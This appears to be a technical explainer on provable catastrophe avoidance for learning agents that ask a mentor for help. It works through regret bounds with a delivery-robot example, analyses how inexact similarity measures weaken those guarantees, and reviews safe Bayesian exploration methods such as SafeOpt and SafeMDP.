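- The expected number of questions is at most *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) times a factor that depends on the policy class, the smoothness and the diameter.

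The total damage approaches zero, which is a much stronger result than the usual goal of making the average damage approach zero. The average can fall from one crash per thousand steps to one per million while the number of crashes keeps rising.

The number of mistakes must grow slowly. If it grew as √*T*, as in general bounds for online learning, ε would have to shrink faster than 1/√*T* to keep the damage falling. With two or more coordinates, the number of questions about unfamiliar states could then grow at least as fast as *T*.

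If the robot's million-step run has *n* = 2 coordinates, *L* = 0.1, two actions, a diameter of 1 and *D* = 10, and all hidden constants are 1, then *k* = 100,000 and ε = 0.01. The robot makes about 100 mistakes, and each lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the expected damage is at most 0.1. This means the robot's chance of causing a catastrophe is at most about 10 percentage points higher than the mentor's would be in the same states.

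The algorithm needs both parts to achieve this. Without the distance test, a single mistake could cause a loss as large as *L* times the diameter, which is 0.1, and 100 mistakes could cause a total loss of 10. Without a good default algorithm, the distance test would still limit each loss to 0.001, but the robot could incur that loss on every step, for a total of 1,000. Either total would make catastrophe almost certain.

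The robot asks 100,000 random questions, about 100 questions after wrong proposals, and at most 20,000 after right ones, for a total of about 120,000. It asks for help on 12% of steps. If each step takes a second, the run lasts eleven and a half days, and the mentor gets a question roughly every eight seconds.

The constants are reasonable in this example. The limit of 10 mistakes on answered steps is exact when there are 1,024 possible gloss limits, and a flat region of diameter 1 fits just over 9,000 points spaced 0.01 apart, close to the 10,000 per action assumed above. The constants are less reasonable if the gloss limit can be any number. The weighted-voting algorithm's proven bound then corresponds to a *D* of about 28, even with uniformly random states, which raises the damage bound to about 0.28.

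A longer run improves all the rates. At *T* = 10^12, with *D* still at 10, the robot makes about 1,000 mistakes, but each does at most 0.00001 damage, so the damage bound falls to 0.01. The ask-for-help percentage falls to about 1%.

Plaut and colleagues also bound the ratio between the agent's and the mentor's chances of surviving the whole run. They assume the chance of surviving any single step stays above some minimum μ₀, and they divide the bound on the damage by μ₀. If even the worst action leaves a 50% chance of survival, the bound in the example becomes 0.2. The robot's chance of surviving the run is then on average at least e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of the mentor's chance in the same states.

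### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Avoiding harm in the same states as the mentor doesn't necessarily mean earning as much as the mentor, who might have reached better states, such as Heaven instead of Hell. The third reduction deals with this by splitting the reward regret into two parts:

- *State-based regret* is the reward lost because the agent reaches worse states than the mentor would have. It compares what the mentor's actions would earn in the mentor's states with what they would earn in the agent's states.
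- *Action-based regret* is the reward lost because the agent takes worse actions in the states it does reach.

Action-based regret is easy to bound. The agent loses nothing when it takes the mentor's action and at most 1 when it doesn't, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the example, 100 mistakes add at most 100 to this regret.

For state-based regret, the argument compares two robots that start in the same place, one controlled by the mentor and one by the algorithm. At first, they are equally likely to be in any given set of states. The gap between their probabilities can grow only when the algorithm's robot takes a different action from the mentor's. By local generalization of the transition probabilities, each such step adds at most *L*ε to the gap. The gap at any time is therefore at most the total damage, which is 0.1 in the example.

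Differences in the states reached can then change each step's expected reward by at most 0.1, or 100,000 in total over 1,000,000 steps. Adding the action-based part brings the bound on reward regret to 100,100. If the mentor would earn a reward of 1 on every step, the robot earns at least about 900,000 on average.

The multiplication by *T* accounts for irreversible errors. A robot that falls down the stairs on its tenth step loses the reward of every later step, so even a small probability of an early fall can cause a large expected loss of reward. The multiplication also explains why the damage has to approach zero. If the damage levelled off at 0.1, the robot could keep losing 10% of the mentor's reward however long it ran.

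Theorem 9 gives this bound, the action-based regret plus *T* times the damage. Theorem 8 gives a slightly simpler one, (*T* + 1) times the damage, if rewards also satisfy local generalization. Combining Theorem 9 with the earlier results gives the main guarantee, Theorem 10:

reward regret ≤ *L* · *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) · *D*,

again without constant factors. The number of questions is the same as before, because the algorithm is the same. Both grow more slowly than *T*, so both the average regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

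An algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also earns high reward because the damage bound has to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. A robot that never moves avoids falling down the stairs, but one such payoff function could be the probability of moving into the wing full of customers. "Catastrophe" would then mean failing to get there, and a motionless robot would fail to meet the bound if the mentor would have gone.

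The agent never observes the payoffs. Its behaviour depends only on the states and the mentor's answers, so a single run satisfies the bound for every admissible payoff function, and the designers don't have to define catastrophe in advance.

The disadvantage is that the agent also ignores rewards. It learns to do what the mentor does, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of crashing, so does an agent with no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

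The smoothness condition is also harder to meet in a Markov decision process, because it applies to the robot's own movements. After any action, the distribution of the next state must spread over a large enough part of the state space. In a continuous space, a robot that always ends up exactly where it steers violates this condition for every σ above zero. The robot's guarantee then requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which rules out even a gloss limit that can take any value.

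### The cost of more coordinates

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of coordinates rises. The table uses the same million-step run and changes only *n*. The last column gives the run length at which random questions fall to 1% of steps.

| *n* | Threshold ε | Random questions *k* | Limit on questions after right proposals | Damage bound | Steps until random questions fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
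| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.10 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 570,000 | 0.53 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 934,000 | 1,740,000 | 0.93 | 10^404 |

With ten coordinates, the two limits on questions add up to more than a million, so the theorem doesn't rule out a question on every step. With 100 coordinates, the threshold is 0.87 in a region only 1 across, so the distance test would treat most of the region as similar to a single stored state. At 1,000 steps per second, a run of 10^44 steps would take far longer than the age of the universe.

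The cause is the number of neighbourhoods the mentor has to cover. Halving ε multiplies the limit on questions about unfamiliar states by 4 when *n* = 2 and by 1,024 when *n* = 10. The threshold therefore has to stay large when there are many coordinates, which makes each mistake worse. To compensate, the default algorithm must make fewer mistakes, which requires more random questions.

The bounds are this high mainly because the agent must learn separately about each neighbourhood of a large space, not because some errors are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012, for tasks with infinitely many states in which every error is recoverable. The bounds are worst-case limits, so a robot that spends most of its time in a few corridors may need to ask far fewer questions about unfamiliar states. It would still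 ask all the random questions, since their number depends only on *T* and *n*.

The agent in the theorem starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking. Starting with recorded demonstrations could help. For example, a company could load the store with thousands of hours of a person's driving before the robot's first trip. Plaut and colleagues expect this could improve the bounds significantly, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space during the run.

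The designers also need to know *n*, since both settings depend on it. So although the agent can leave the distance computation to a detector without knowing the encoding, somebody has to know how many coordinates that encoding has. The units matter too. The formula for ε gives 0.01 whether distances are in metres or millimetres, but a threshold of 0.01 millimetres makes the robot much safer, and leads to far more questions, than one of 0.01 metres.

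### Limits of the guarantee

Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is the amount of computation it needs. For a million-step run and a VC dimension of 1, the list of policies can have up to 41 million entries, and the weighted vote uses all of them at every step. With a VC dimension of 2, the limit rises to about 1.7 × 10^15 entries. Some methods avoid writing out such a list, but Plaut and colleagues leave applying them to this algorithm for future work.

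The designers must also know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. A larger class is more likely to contain it but takes longer to learn, and the impossibility result for arbitrarily complicated mentors applies if the class has unlimited complexity. If a human mentor's decisions also depend on mood or fatigue, no fixed policy describes them. *Avoiding Catastrophe* leaves open whether a finite VC dimension is enough in general when an adversary chooses the exact inputs. Plaut and colleagues show that it is enough for at least some classes with an infinite Littlestone dimension.

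The theorem also assumes full observability, meaning that the agent observes everything relevant to what happens next. A delivery robot doesn't meet this assumption because it can't see around corners, so two junctions that look identical to its sensors may differ in whether someone is approaching.

The settings also depend on the length of the run. Plaut and colleagues say that a standard "doubling trick" removes the need to know this length in advance. The agent starts with settings for a short run, and each time a run ends, it restarts with settings for one twice as long. This works well for average regret when errors are recoverable. It seems less suitable for catastrophes, because harm from the first short run remains in the total however long the robot continues. A robot with no planned end date could keep that harm small by starting with settings for a very long run, but the total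 would no longer approach zero.

Finally, the agent must compute distances perfectly. In Lemma 18, this ensures that when the measured distance is at most ε, the mentor took the same action in a state that is actually within ε of the current one. In Lemma 23, it ensures that a stored state that is actually nearby is also measured as nearby, so the agent would have recognised it and not asked again.

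## How errors in measured similarity change the guarantee

Plaut calls perfect similarity computation "unrealistic", but Plaut and colleagues leave the case of inexact distances open. No published theorem appears to cover this case for an agent that asks a mentor for help.

Related fields have a similar gap. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner repeatedly observes a situation, picks an option and receives a payoff. *Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information* (2009) presents an algorithm that divides the space of situations and options into regions and refines the division over time. Its guarantees require a distance that limits how fast payoffs change, and its main open questions are about using lower-quality similarity information.

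Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied learners that may answer "I don't know" instead of making a prediction. Earlier theory assumed that such a learner could represent its environment without error. Szita and Szepesvári dropped this assumption and found that efficient reinforcement learning is still possible, though learning can be substantially slower. The errors they allowed are in the learner's model of its environment, not in the test that decides when to answer "I don't know."

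The lemmas behind Algorithm 2 are still enough to work out how wrong distances affect it. The bounds below are derived from those lemmas and are not published theorems. They are upper bounds, so a large value means that the proof no longer rules out harm, not that harm will follow.

### Which errors change the robot's behaviour

Algorithm 2 uses the detector only to compare a distance with the familiarity threshold ε. This should be the *true distance* from the current state to the nearest stored state in which the mentor took the proposed action, but with an imperfect detector the robot uses a *reported distance* instead. The error matters only if the two distances are on opposite sides of ε. For example, if ε = 0.2 and the true distance between polished stone and tile is 0.51, a reported distance of 0.3 makes no difference, but a reported distance of 0.1 causes a miss.

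A miss, in which the true distance is above ε but the reported distance is ε or less, does harm only if the default algorithm has proposed the wrong action. If the proposal was right, the robot does what the mentor would have done and only loses the chance to store the mentor's answer. A false alarm does not make the robot less safe than the mentor, because the mentor takes over.

The reported distances don't have to obey the rules of geometry. For instance, the reported distance from carpet to tile may differ from the reported distance from tile to carpet. The proofs apply local generalization and the spacing argument to the true distances, so the reported distances only have to be close enough to the true ones.

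The derivations assume that the measured distance may be wrong but the observed state is correct. If dust corrupts the gloss reading, the default algorithm also receives a wrong state. Two floors that need different actions may then look identical. If they do, no policy in the class fits all the mentor's answers, and the limit on mistakes no longer follows. A faulty sensor can therefore do more harm than the bounds below allow.

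Many out-of-distribution detectors return one score per state, whatever action the agent proposes. Ignoring the action can also cause large errors, as in the earlier example where such a rule let the robot drive onto polished stone. Comparing states separately for each action would remove this kind of error, but better sensors would not.

### Distances that are too small

Suppose the detector may under-report distances, but only to a limited extent:

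true distance ≤ *c* · (reported distance) + η.

The factor *c* ≥ 1 allows for a proportional error and η ≥ 0 for a fixed one. The robot acts alone only if the reported distance is at most ε, so some stored state with the same action is truly within *c*ε + η. By local generalization, a mistake then costs at most *L*(*c*ε + η) instead of *L*ε. The limit on the number of mistakes stays the same as long as the detector always makes the same error in the same circumstances. The total is therefore

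expected damage ≤ *L*(*c*ε + η) · (*T*/*k*)*D*.

With the standard settings for *k* and ε, this becomes

expected damage ≤ *cL* · *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) · *D* + η*L* · *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)) · *D*.

The first term is *c* times the bound for exact distances, so it still approaches zero as runs get longer. The second term grows with *T* because the number of mistakes rises while the fixed part of each loss stays the same.

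The delivery robot's million-step run had *n* = 2, *L* = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and at most 100 mistakes on average. These values gave a damage bound of 0.1 and a reward regret of at most 100,100. If the detector can report half the true distance, *c* = 2, so the damage bound doubles to 0.2 and the bound on reward regret rises to 200,100. The action-based part of the regret bound is still 100.

A fixed error of η = 0.05 weakens the guarantee more, raising the damage bound to 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.05) × 100 = 0.6 and the reward regret bound to 600,100. If the mentor would earn 1,000,000, the robot is guaranteed only about 400,000 on average, compared with 900,000 when distances are exact. If even the worst action leaves a 50% chance of surviving the step, the robot's guaranteed chance of surviving the run falls from 82% of the mentor's chance in the same states to about 30% of it.

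The reward bound stops being informative when the damage bound reaches about 1. The reward bound is then about *T*, and no robot can fall more than *T* behind the mentor anyway. In the example, this happens at η = 0.09 if there is no proportional error, or at *c* = 10 if there is no fixed error.

A fixed error raises the damage bound more in longer runs. At *T* = 10^12, the bound is 0.01 with exact distances but about 5 with η = 0.05. Under the standard settings, with *c* = 1 and *D* constant, the bound reaches its minimum, 2*LD*√η, at the run length where ε equals η. For η = 0.05, the minimum is about 0.45, at 8,000 steps.

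To keep the original rate, the fixed error η must shrink about as fast as ε. With two coordinates, it would have to fall from about 0.01 to about 0.0001 as the number of steps *T* grows from 10^6 to 10^12. Even for the damage to approach zero more slowly, η must shrink faster than *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), or more than tenfold over the same range. A sensor's error usually doesn't depend on how many steps are planned.

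With ten coordinates, η = 0.05 raises the damage bound only from 0.53 to 0.63, because an extra 0.05 matters less when the threshold is already 0.28. However, the guarantee was already weak at 0.53.

### Why more questions don't fully repair this

Asking more random questions reduces mistakes, but *k* must grow in proportion to *T* to keep the second term from growing, so the robot never becomes self-sufficient.

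Algorithm 2 can still cause damage even if it asks a question on every step, because it doesn't act on the answers to its random questions. The default algorithm may make *D* = 10 mistakes, so at η = 0.05 the damage bound is 0.1 × 0.06 × 10 = 0.06.

A modified robot could follow the mentor's answer whenever it asks. If it asks at random on a fraction *p* of steps, it avoids that fraction of its mistakes, and the fixed error adds at most *L*η*D*(1 − *p*)/*p* to the damage. This bound is 0.05 at *p* = 1/2 and reaches zero only at *p* = 1, when the mentor controls the robot at every step.

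### Distances that are too large

Over-reporting has a separate limit:

reported distance ≤ *c*′ · (true distance) + η′.

This error doesn't raise the damage bound, but it leads to unnecessary questions. When the robot asks after a right proposal, its reported distance from every stored state with the same action is above ε. The true distances are therefore above (ε − η′)/*c*′. The spacing argument still works with this smaller gap, and limits the number of such questions to roughly

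|*A*| · (*c*′ · diameter/(ε − η′))^*n*.

A proportional error multiplies the limit by *c*′^*n*. In the million-step run, *c*′ = 2 raises the limit from 20,000 to 80,000, so the robot asks on about 18% of steps instead of 12%. With ten coordinates, the same error would multiply the limit by 1,024.

A fixed error has little effect while it is well below ε, but a large effect as it approaches ε. At η′ = 0.005, the limit in the example is again 80,000. At η′ = 0.009, it is 2,000,000, which is more than the number of steps. Once η′ reaches ε = 0.01, the bound fails completely, because the detector may report a distance above ε between two identical states, and the robot could then ask on every step while standing on the same tile.

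Longer runs again make the problem worse, because ε shrinks while the error doesn't. A detector with η′ = 0.001 is adequate for a million steps, but with two coordinates ε falls to 0.001 at a billion steps, and from then on there is no limit on the number of these questions.

### What a different threshold can repair

Designers can use a different threshold τ for the reported distance. Each mistake then causes a loss of at most *L*(*c*τ + η). For each action, the states in which the robot asks for help even though its proposed action was right are at least (τ − η′)/*c*′ apart. Lowering τ improves safety but makes the robot ask more questions.

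Designers can restore the original safety bound by setting the threshold τ to (ε − η)/*c*. A reported distance of τ or less then guarantees a true distance of ε or less, so the loss from each mistake is at most *L*ε. If the detector never reports a distance greater than the true one, this threshold multiplies the limit on questions after right proposals by up to (*c*ε/(ε − η))^*n*. For *c* = 1 and η = 0.005, the robot in the example would use a threshold of 0.005 and might ask 80,000 such questions instead of 20,000.

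This repair works only if η is smaller than ε. If η = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the threshold would have to be negative, so the robot would always ask. With any positive threshold, the guaranteed limit on loss per mistake stays above *L*η.

A consistent proportional error can be fully corrected by adjusting the threshold. If a detector always reports half the true distance, halving the threshold restores both the original safety and the original number of questions. A detector that reports half the distance in some places and the full distance in others also needs the halved threshold, but the robot then asks too often where the detector is accurate. If there are no fixed errors, the spacing after adjusting the threshold is ε/(*cc*′), so only the product *cc*′ matters, which is 1 for the consistent detector and 2 for the inconsistent one.

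Over-reporting distance calls for a higher threshold instead. Raising it to *c*′ε + η′ restores the original limit on questions, but each mistake may then do up to *L*(*c*′ε + η′) damage, even if the detector never under-reports. With *c*′ = 1 and η′ = 0.05, the damage bound is again 0.6.

A fixed margin of error of 0.05 in either direction is harder to handle. To keep the states the robot asks about at least 0.01 apart, the threshold has to be 0.06. The true distance can then be as large as 0.11 when the robot acts alone, which gives a damage bound of 1.1 and a reward bound that guarantees nothing. Any threshold low enough to bring the damage bound below 1 leaves the number of questions unlimited. Asking more questions at random helps. With *k* = 500,000, the robot makes at most 20 mistakes, so the damage bound falls to 0.22 and the reward regret to about 220,000, but the robot asks on about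 52% of steps.

All these repairs require designers to know how large the errors can be. They usually have to estimate this from data when they calibrate the threshold.

### Random errors and the limit on mistakes

So far we have assumed that the detector makes the same error whenever it compares the same states. If its errors are random, we need to recheck the limit on the number of mistakes.

Plaut and colleagues apply that limit by treating the real environment and the distance test as a single adversary, constructed in Lemma 16. They first prove that the default algorithm's simulated history and the mentor's policy together determine everything the robot actually did. This remains true for an inaccurate detector as long as its errors are consistent. If the errors are random, two runs with the same simulated history can differ in whether the robot stored a state, so the proof fails as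 written.

Averaging the adversary over the possible real histories restores the smoothness condition. Given a simulated history, the next state follows a mixture of the distributions for those real histories. If none of these distributions concentrates too heavily on any region, their mixture doesn't either. Plaut and colleagues average in a similar way in Lemma 14, where they condition on which steps include a random question. Smoothness isn't needed when the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension.

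The repair assumes that past detector errors affect the next state only through the robot's actions. This could fail if rain both blinds the detector and makes the floor slippery, but the state description leaves out the rain. The errors would then carry information about what will happen next. The theorem already excludes this case by assuming full observability.

### Random misses

Suppose that whenever the robot should ask, it fails to do so with probability δ, regardless of whether the default algorithm's proposal is right. A miss can cost up to 1, since the payoff is a probability. With at most (*T*/*k*)*D* mistakes on average, random misses add at most

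δ · (*T*/*k*)*D*

to the expected damage.

In the million-step run, a miss rate of 1% can add as much as 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the damage bound, raising it from about 0.1 to about 1.1. The reward bound stops guaranteeing anything at a miss rate of about 0.9%. The miss rate has to be 0.1% or lower to add no more damage than the exact-distance algorithm already allows. To preserve the guarantee's original rate, the miss rate also has to fall about as fast as ε as runs get longer.

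The guarantee is stronger if the detector can misjudge distances but never labels a state familiar when the store has no example of the proposed action. Local generalization then limits each loss to *L* times the diameter, or 0.1 in the example. A 1% miss rate adds at most 0.1, for a total of 0.2 and a reward regret of about 200,100.

Even without this limit, a more direct argument gives a usable reward bound. The general bound multiplies the expected damage by *T*, but a robot can't lose more than the whole run's reward, however many harmful misses occur. An imaginary twin whose detector never misses when the proposal is wrong would behave identically to the robot until the robot's first harmful miss. The twin makes at most 100 mistakes on average, so the probability that the robot has no harmful miss is at least 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it does have one, it loses at most 1,000,000. Its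 reward regret is therefore at most about 100,100 + 634,000 = 734,100, which leaves about 266,000 of the mentor's 1,000,000.

### Misses that coincide with mistakes

The calculation changes if misses tend to happen when the default algorithm is wrong. The million-step run has at most 100 mistakes on average, so misses on 0.01% of steps could coincide with every mistake. The distance test would then give no protection. The damage bound would be 100, or 10 if local generalization limits each loss to 0.1, and either value makes the reward bound vacuous.

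Designers can't tell from a detector's overall accuracy whether this will happen. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of unfamiliar floors and misses the other 1%, which are the waxed stone floors. If the default algorithm is wrong only about waxed stone, the detector misses every floor where the algorithm is wrong. Designers therefore need to know the miss rate on states where the default algorithm is wrong, which is harder to measure because such states are rare.

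A detector's misses and a controller's mistakes can easily have the same cause. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The training images showed clear mornings, but in each of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds. The estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. A distance test that relied on the same estimates could fail at the same time as the controller.

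Smoothness offers some protection against a fixed blind spot, meaning a region where the detector always misses. If the blind spot covers a share *b* of the state space under the uniform distribution, the robot lands in it on at most *bT*/σ steps on average. This limits the harmful misses without assuming that misses and mistakes are independent. But if each miss can do up to 1 unit of damage, then over a million steps with σ = 0.01, the blind spot must cover at most a billionth of the space to add no more than 0.1 to the damage bound.

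Sinha and colleagues come closest to a published guarantee for an imperfect detector. When the detector's anomaly score crosses a threshold, their system switches to a fallback plan that doesn't use the neural network. They set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses a sample of earlier results, in this case from trial runs in the new conditions, to keep errors below a chosen rate.

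Observations within a run depend heavily on one another, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate over whole runs rather than single moments. The system then satisfies its safety constraints throughout a run of limited length with at least a chosen probability. They assume nothing about the detector's quality, but a poor detector makes the system more cautious. The guarantee doesn't cover learning, regret or questions to a mentor.

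A guarantee of this form would also help Algorithm 2. Suppose calibration kept the probability of any harmful miss during the whole run at or below 5%. The comparison with the imaginary twin would then add at most 50,000 to the reward regret bound, for a total of 150,100, even if misses and mistakes were strongly related. Suitable trials are hard to obtain, because the trial runs must themselves be safe and a robot that keeps learning may later visit different states from the ones in its trials.

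### Random false alarms

If the detector raises a false alarm in a familiar state with probability α, the robot asks at most α*T* extra questions on average. At α = 1%, this adds about 10,000 questions to the million-step run, which raises the share of steps on which the robot asks for help from 12% to about 13%. The bounds stay at 0.1 for damage and 100,100 for reward regret.

A constant false alarm rate α still prevents the robot from becoming self-sufficient, because the share of steps on which it asks for help can approach zero only if α does too. Over 10^12 steps, a robot that measures distance exactly asks for help on about 1% of them, and a false alarm rate of 1% roughly doubles that share.

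### Noise in the nearest distance

Random noise in individual distances doesn't necessarily produce misses and false alarms at a constant rate. The robot uses the smallest of many reported distances, and the smallest of many noisy numbers tends to be too small, even if each number is right on average.

For example, suppose the robot reaches a floor that is 0.2 away from every relevant stored state, and ε = 0.01. Each comparison has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance that a particular comparison gives 0.01 or less is only about 7 in 100,000. The chance that at least one does is 0.7% with 100 stored states and about 51% with 10,000. A robot with this detector would therefore become less safe as it gathered more experience. If the noise came from the current reading and shifted all the distances equally, the number of stored states would not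 affect this chance.

If the noise is independent, averaging four measurements of each distance halves its standard deviation, and the chance of a miss with 10,000 stored states falls below one in a billion. Detecting states just beyond the threshold takes far more measurements. To reduce the standard deviation to half of ε, the robot must average 100 measurements of each distance in the million-step run, and a million measurements in a run of 10^12 steps.

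Failing to flag a state just beyond the threshold does little harm. If the robot treats a state at a true distance of 0.015 as familiar, the loss from a mistake there is at most 0.0015 instead of 0.001. A modest number of repeated measurements therefore removes the most dangerous errors.

*Nearest Neighbor Search Under Uncertainty* (2021) deals with the related problem of finding the nearest neighbour with high probability, in as few distance queries as possible, when each query returns a noisy but unbiased estimate. If the searcher averages a fixed number of measurements per distance, that number must be at least the inverse square of the gap between the nearest and second-nearest distances. The searcher doesn't know this gap in advance, so it can't choose the right number. The robot has an easier task because it doesn't need to identify the nearest state. The difficulty of its task depends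 on the gap between the true distance and ε, which the robot also doesn't know in advance.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces error only if the errors differ from one measurement to the next. Dust on a gloss sensor affects every reading in the same way, so averaging a hundred readings does not remove the error it causes.

### Errors and repairs

In the table, "questions" means questions to the mentor, and *M* is the limit (*T*/*k*)*D* on the expected number of mistakes. Each row covers one error by itself.

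| Error | Effect on safety | Effect on questions | Repair and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting by a factor of up to *c* | Multiplies the damage bound by up to *c* | No increase in the bound | Divide the threshold by *c*; up to *c*^*n* times as many questions after right proposals |
| Under-reporting by up to a fixed η | Adds up to *L*η*M*, which grows with the run | No increase in the bound | Lower the threshold by η, which works only if η < ε; otherwise measure more accurately |
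| Over-reporting by a factor of up to *c*′ | None | Up to *c*′^*n* times as many after right proposals | Multiply the threshold by *c*′; each mistake may cost up to *c*′ times as much |
| Over-reporting by up to a fixed η′ | None | Up to (ε/(ε − η′))^*n* times as many after right proposals; no limit once η′ reaches ε | Raise the threshold by η′; adds up to *L*η′ to the cost of each mistake |
| Random misses at rate δ, independent of mistakes | Adds up to δ*M* | No increase in the bound | Average repeated measurements, or ask more random questions |
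| Misses that coincide with mistakes | Can remove the distance test's protection entirely | No increase in the bound | Use a detector that fails for different reasons from the default algorithm; calibrate over whole runs |
| Random false alarms at rate α | None | Adds up to α*T* | Average repeated measurements, or raise the threshold at some cost in safety |
| One score for all actions | Can hide a large distance for the proposed action | Can fall, because the robot fails to ask | Compare states separately for each action |

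## Proven results on safe exploration with a wrong similarity measure

Researchers have directly analysed wrong similarity measures in a related field, safe exploration with Gaussian processes. The algorithms in this field have no mentor. They start from a few points known to be safe, measure the safety of each point they visit, and use similarity to decide which new points they may try.

Their similarity measure is a *kernel*, which is large when two points are alike. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

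k(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−(*x* − *x′*)² / 2ℓ²).

The similarity equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *length scale* ℓ sets how fast it falls. Two points a metre apart have a similarity of 0.61 if ℓ is 1 metre and 0.97 if ℓ is 4 metres.

A *Gaussian process* uses the kernel to predict values at unmeasured points. For each point it gives a mean μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is small near measured points. The algorithm uses the confidence band μ(*x*) ± βσ(*x*) and treats its lower edge as the worst case.

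The required size of β depends on the *norm* of the true function. The kernel defines a space of functions that are sums of bumps shaped like the kernel, and the norm measures how large and uneven the sum is. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. The designers supply an upper limit *B* on the norm.

### Extending a safe region

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, which looks for the best setting of some system without ever testing a setting whose value is below a safety threshold *h*. If *x* is already certified as safe, SafeOpt also certifies any point *x′* for which

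(lower edge at *x*) − *L* · (distance from *x* to *x′*) ≥ *h*.

*L* is now the Lipschitz constant of the safety value, the fastest rate at which that value can change. SafeOpt tests the certified point with the widest band among those that could be the best or enlarge the safe region. With a chosen probability, every test is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a nearly optimal point within the region it can safely reach. The proof requires the right kernel and valid bounds on the norm, *L* and the noise.

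SafeOpt can jump to any certified point, but a robot has to travel there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore presents SafeMDP, which also requires that the robot can reach the new state from the certified region and has a safe route back. The proof covers finitely many states and assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action leads, so only the safety values are unknown.

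Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of Mars, where a simulated rover had to avoid slopes that were too steep. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. However, the researchers had to tune the kernel to make exploration both safe and useful, and a rover on unmapped ground could not tune it by trial and error.

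### A wrong Lipschitz constant

Suppose the delivery robot explores a corridor with a mark every metre. Its safety value is its grip minus the grip it needs, so the threshold is 0. The value is 1 at the start and falls by 0.2 per metre, and the first 5 metres are therefore safe. All readings are exact.

With the true constant, *L* = 0.2, the robot certifies everything up to the 5-metre mark. If the designers assume *L* = 0.1, it certifies everything up to the 10-metre mark, including five unsafe marks. Further readings don't correct this, because wherever the robot stands on the safe stretch, it certifies twice the remaining safe distance.

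If the designers assume *L* = 0.4, the robot certifies 2 metres, then 3, then 4, and stops one mark short of the limit. If they assume *L* = 1.2, it cannot certify even the first mark, so it never moves.

SafeOpt uses *L* only to multiply distances, so halving *L* has the same effect as halving every distance. This is the under-reporting error from the previous section with *c* = 2.

### A wrong length scale or norm

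Sui and colleagues note that SafeOpt can also work without *L*, by certifying any point where the band's lower edge is above the threshold. Safety then depends entirely on the kernel and the norm limit.

Suppose the robot has taken one exact reading of 1 at the start of another corridor. The mean μ at *x* is then k(*x*, 0), the standard deviation σ is √(1 − k(*x*, 0)²), and a valid band is μ ± *B*σ. Let the correct values be ℓ = 1 metre and *B* = 3.

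One metre from the start, the right kernel gives a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The lower edge is about −1.8, so the robot stays away. If the designers assume a length scale of 4 metres, the mean rises to 0.97 and the standard deviation falls to 0.25. This raises the lower edge to 0.23, so the robot certifies the spot. But the true safety value there could be as low as −1.6 and still be consistent with the reading and the right assumptions.

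A norm limit that is too small narrows the band without changing the mean. Half a metre from the start, the mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.47. The band's lower edge is −0.53 with *B* = 3 but 0.18 with *B* = 1.5, so halving the limit certifies a point where the true value could be −0.45.

In this example, the robot certifies everything within ℓ√(ln(1 + 1/*B*²)) of its reading:

| Assumed length scale | Assumed norm limit | Certified distance |
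|---|---|---|
| 1 m (right) | 3 (right) | 0.32 m |
| 4 m | 3 | 1.30 m |
| 1 m | 1.5 | 0.61 m |
| 0.25 m | 3 | 0.08 m |
| 1 m | 30 | 0.03 m |

The last two rows are safe, but a robot that moves in steps of 10 cm would never leave the start.

### How often a wrong band leads to unsafe tests

The multiplier in SafeOpt's proof is the square root of 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure and γ measures how much *t* readings can reveal about the function. At the tenth reading, with δ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the multiplier is above 300. Almost nothing could be certified as safe with a band that wide, so Turchetta and colleagues used a multiplier of about 1.4 for the rover.

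Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation of SafeOpt they know of uses such a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. They tested the consequences on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, with 10,000 runs on each. The versions with a stated norm limit used a newer, much tighter formula for the band and allowed a 1% chance of failure. "Final performance" is how far the function's value at the chosen point had risen from the safety threshold toward the function's maximum.

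| SafeOpt setting | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe test | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm limit 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm limit 10 (right) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm limit 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function. With a norm limit of 2.5, the failure rate on one function was more than 13 times the allowed 1%, even though the average across functions was within it.

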